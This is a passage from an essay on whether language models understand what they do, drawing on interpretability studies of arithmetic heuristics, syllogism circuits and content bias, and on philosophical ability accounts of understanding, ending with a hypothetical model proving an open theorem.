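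Each of these neurons responds to a simple pattern. One is active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. Many of them add a little to the score of 158, and together they give it the highest score, although none of them singles it out. The researchers matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to patterns of this kind and called the collection a "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb.

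To check that the model relies on these rules, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points, and by more on problems that fitted the pattern. It didn't fall further partly because neurons for other patterns still made the right answer more likely. Switching off neurons for several patterns that fitted the same problem reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons for patterns that didn't fit it.

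The researchers tested their hypothesis that the model fails when too few rules apply to a problem by comparing 50 wrong answers with 50 right ones. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total. Queloz and Beckmann cite these neurons as an example of circuitry that stays inactive when it is needed. Some neurons do fail to respond to problems that fit their pattern, but the measure of total support can't distinguish a neuron that doesn't respond from one that responds and has little effect.

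In saved copies of another model, Pythia-6.9B, these rules built up gradually from the earliest copy that could calculate well. Nikankin and colleagues found no sign of a different method before them, so the rules did not replace memorised answers in the way that grokking would suggest.

Whether such a collection of rules of thumb amounts to understanding addition depends on how well it works as a whole. The 28 neurons that Llama uses for sums, months and hours would also look like rules of thumb if examined one at a time. An ability theorist has no reason to object to many crude rules if together they cover every case. In practice, the collection doesn't cover every case, and its failures don't fall into a category that a person could state in advance, such as "sums that need carrying".

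### Valid arguments with implausible conclusions

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion. It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are, so validity doesn't depend on whether the conclusion is true. "All canines are cats, all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats" is valid (assuming there are canines), though its first premise and conclusion are false. People often accept invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions, and language models have the same weakness.

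Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, measured it with 1,280 syllogisms covering all 64 combinations of premises. Half had true conclusions and half had false ones. The table shows the percentage of test syllogisms whose validity each of two models judged correctly, first when answering at once and then after reasoning in writing.

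| Argument | Qwen2.5-32B, at once | Qwen2.5-32B, in writing | Qwen3-14B, at once | Qwen3-14B, in writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, true conclusion | 100.0 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 95.3 |
| Valid, false conclusion | 60.9 | 93.1 | 60.9 | 92.5 |
| Invalid, true conclusion | 67.5 | 86.6 | 90.8 | 99.1 |
| Invalid, false conclusion | 98.0 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |

The content effect is the average advantage a model gets when the truth of the conclusion points to the right answer. For Qwen2.5-32B answering at once, it is

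$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(100.0 - 60.9) + (98.0 - 67.5)\big] = 34.8 \text{ points}.$$

Written reasoning reduced it to under 10 points, and to between 1 and 2 for Qwen3-14B. The weights stayed the same, so much of the failure was due to the conditions under which the models had to answer. Queloz and Beckmann mention that sound circuitry can also fail to show in this way, since a single pass through the layers may be too short to use it properly.

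Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. They subtracted the average activations for arguments that a model classified as invalid from those for arguments it classified as valid, which gave them a direction for validity. They found a direction for truth in the same way. The similarity between the two directions was between 0.53 and 0.64, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. For two unrelated concepts used as controls, it was between −0.17 and 0.13. Adding the truth direction to the activations could change whether a model classified an argument as valid. These models therefore seem to represent "valid" and "true" partly as the same thing.

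Queloz and Beckmann describe the problem differently, as a circuit for logical form whose correct verdict gets drowned out by mechanisms that respond to content. The circuit comes from Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, who studied GPT-2 Medium. They gave it arguments with letters, such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", and checked whether it preferred C to B. The circuit works in four steps:

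1. Heads in early layers favour B, because "all A are" was followed by B in the first premise.
2. Other heads detect that B occurs in both premises.
3. A further head uses this to lower the score of B.
4. Later heads carry C to the end of the sentence, where it wins.

For arguments with letters, the circuit was both necessary and sufficient. Removing it reduced performance, and keeping only the circuit fully restored performance. For arguments with words, the circuit was still necessary, but it was sufficient only when the premises were true. An example with a false premise is "All pilots are people. All people are blond. Therefore, all pilots are".

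This is weaker evidence that content drowns out the circuit than it first appears. The circuit on its own did worse than the whole model on arguments with false premises, whereas switching off content-based heads should have helped if they were merely overriding the circuit. The model was apparently using other heads to get these arguments right. Kim and colleagues have better evidence that content interferes. Replacing the subject ("pilots") should not affect whether "blond" or "people" comes next. The corresponding change had almost no effect in arguments with letters, but in arguments with words it substantially weakened the model's preference for the right answer.

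The task also differs from judging validity, since "all pilots are people" repeats a premise and so also follows from the premises. The circuit does not give the model a general grasp of logic. Across 15 valid forms of syllogism, the model's accuracy ranged from 4 to 84 per cent, and Kim and colleagues found the circuit necessary and sufficient for all four forms where accuracy reached 60 per cent.

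In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to correct the bias in models that judged validity. They generated about 16,000 arguments and altered the models' activations in a direction that separated right answers from wrong ones. The best method raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B from 77.8 to 92.6 per cent. It chose which way to shift the activations by comparing those for each new argument with those of labelled examples and taking a vote among the closest. The result shows that the activations contained information about validity that the model wasn't using fully. But because the researchers' program did part of the judging, the result doesn't show that the model already had a sound circuit that only needed to be controlled. Steering also carried over unevenly, lowering the accuracy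 of Gemma 2 9B from 62.2 to 52.2 per cent on a different logic task.

The bias is well established, but its cause is uncertain. It may come from competition between a good circuit and bad ones, or from a confused idea of validity. The difference matters for Queloz and Beckmann's account because a model whose good circuit is outcompeted has some depth of understanding but a poor hold, whereas a model that confuses validity with truth has less understanding to begin with.

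### Replies from human thinking and from ability accounts

One could reply that human thinking also runs on parallel processes. Psychologists explain people's bias towards believable conclusions by competition between fast, intuitive thinking and slower, analytical thinking. Different brain structures can also perform the same function. If parallel processes don't stop us from inferring one ability from another in people, it is unclear why they should stop us in models.

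Queloz and Beckmann accept the comparison but answer that people have learned to connect the pieces of what they know. Someone who studied Kepler's laws years ago may remember only fragments, but if she has to explain them to her children, she gets out pen and paper and revises until the fragments fit. She thus unifies her understanding through effort, often with help. Models that reason in writing can do something similar. In an experiment they cite, a small added program determined when a model would plan, check or backtrack, which closed most of the gap between the model and a version fully trained to reason. The difference between people and models is therefore one of degree, but Queloz and Beckmann give no figures for how closely the abilities go together in either.

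Avigad would question whether the abilities need a common source. He sets aside how a person or a machine implements the bundle of abilities that makes up understanding, so his account does not require the bundle to have one cause. If a model can explain a proof, adapt it and find the gap in a bad version, it has those abilities even if three separate circuits produce them. Without a common source, an ability theorist loses a shortcut in testing and has to test each ability separately.

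An ability can have several sources and still be real. Someone who can get home by bus or on foot can do so more reliably than someone who depends on the bus. Queloz and Beckmann agree, and treat backup circuits as a strength. This challenges Davies's condition for tacit knowledge, which requires a common cause behind inputs and outputs that follow a pattern. It also weakens Evans's test, which looks for abilities that disappear together after damage, because a second circuit may take over and preserve them.

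Still, separate abilities must be able to inform one another. In a couple whose house burned down, one person might be able to recite how faulty wiring starts fires but never notice a frayed cord, while the other notices frayed cords but doesn't know why they matter. Together they have much of what Hills requires, but neither understands very well why the house burned down. A model that states a rhyme scheme and then breaks it resembles this couple. If it checked its draft against its own explanation and corrected the line, the two abilities would be working together, whether or not they shared any circuits.

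### Which system has the ability

If the couple talk to each other, it might be fair to say that they understand the fire together. The answer then depends on what counts as the system. Chen and colleagues distinguish four levels:

- A base system is a general technique, such as the transformer, before anyone has trained it. "Do large language models understand language?" is a question at this level. For people, the counterpart would be a question about the human species.
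- A trained system is a particular model with fixed weights, such as GPT-3.5. Its counterpart would be the graduates of a particular language school.
- An embedded system is a trained model with access to resources that it uses as it works, such as the internet or step-by-step guidance from a person. A graduate doing logic with pencil and paper is comparable.
- A distributed system is the whole made up of a model and its resources, or of several models. Its understanding need not reside in any one member, just as the scientific community may understand something that no single scientist does.

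A circuit is smaller than anything on this list. Evidence about the network that adds modulo 113 can show that transformers are able to form a general procedure, but not that every transformer does. At the larger end of the scale, Chen and colleagues point out that many products sold as a single model pass each question to one of several models behind the scenes. A user who asks whether "it" understands may be asking about more than one system.

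The syllogism results show why the level matters. When Qwen2.5-32B answers at once, it has serious trouble with valid arguments that have false conclusions. It has much less trouble when it can write before answering. The weights are the same in both cases, so saying only that the model can or can't judge validity leaves out the conditions under which it has the ability.

### A proof of an open theorem

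A model that reasons in writing can attempt much more than a syllogism, including a theorem that nobody has proved. Suppose nobody had proved that the product of two sums of two squares is also a sum of two squares. A mathematician asks a model whether this is true, and the model writes out the Gaussian-integer proof that Avigad discusses.

If a model proved the answer to an open mathematical question, there would be no existing proof for it to have memorised. That would rule out memorisation, which has been a problem for nearly every easier test. The proof would also be very strong evidence that the model can find the useful steps among far too many possible ones, the ability Avigad places at the centre of mathematical understanding. In Hills's terms, the model would have drawn a conclusion from reasons, which is her third ability, and put those reasons into its own words, which is at least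 part of her second. It would also have found the reasons without knowing in advance which answer they would support. Her fifth ability is easier in that respect, because the person already has the fact.

The proof would leave other abilities untested, such as following someone else's explanation or saying what would happen under different assumptions. The mathematician could ask why the same argument doesn't work for sums of three squares, where the theorem is false. She could also plant an error in the proof and ask the model to find it, or ask for a version that covers numbers of the form a² + 2b². A model that can write such a proof may well be able to do all of this, but the proof alone doesn't show that it can. The network that adds modulo 113 couldn't be tested this way, because it can't reply in words.

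A single proof would also be weak evidence of how reliably the model can produce others. To find out, the mathematician would have to give it many unproved statements, including some false ones, and count its failures and faulty proofs as well as its successes.

No single circuit has the ability to prove such a theorem. A circuit contributes to one token at a time, while a written proof takes many tokens, each of which depends on what the model has already written. The best candidate for having the ability is the model together with its written reasoning. If the mathematician uses a computer program to check the proof, she and the program belong to a larger, distributed system, which establishes that the argument is correct. They add to confidence in the proof, but they don't share the credit for finding the argument if the model found it before they examined it.

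The division would be less clear if several models had worked on the proof together under the mathematician's guidance. The ability to prove the theorem would then belong primarily to the whole team, including her. To find out how much of that ability any one model has, someone would have to test how far it gets without the others.
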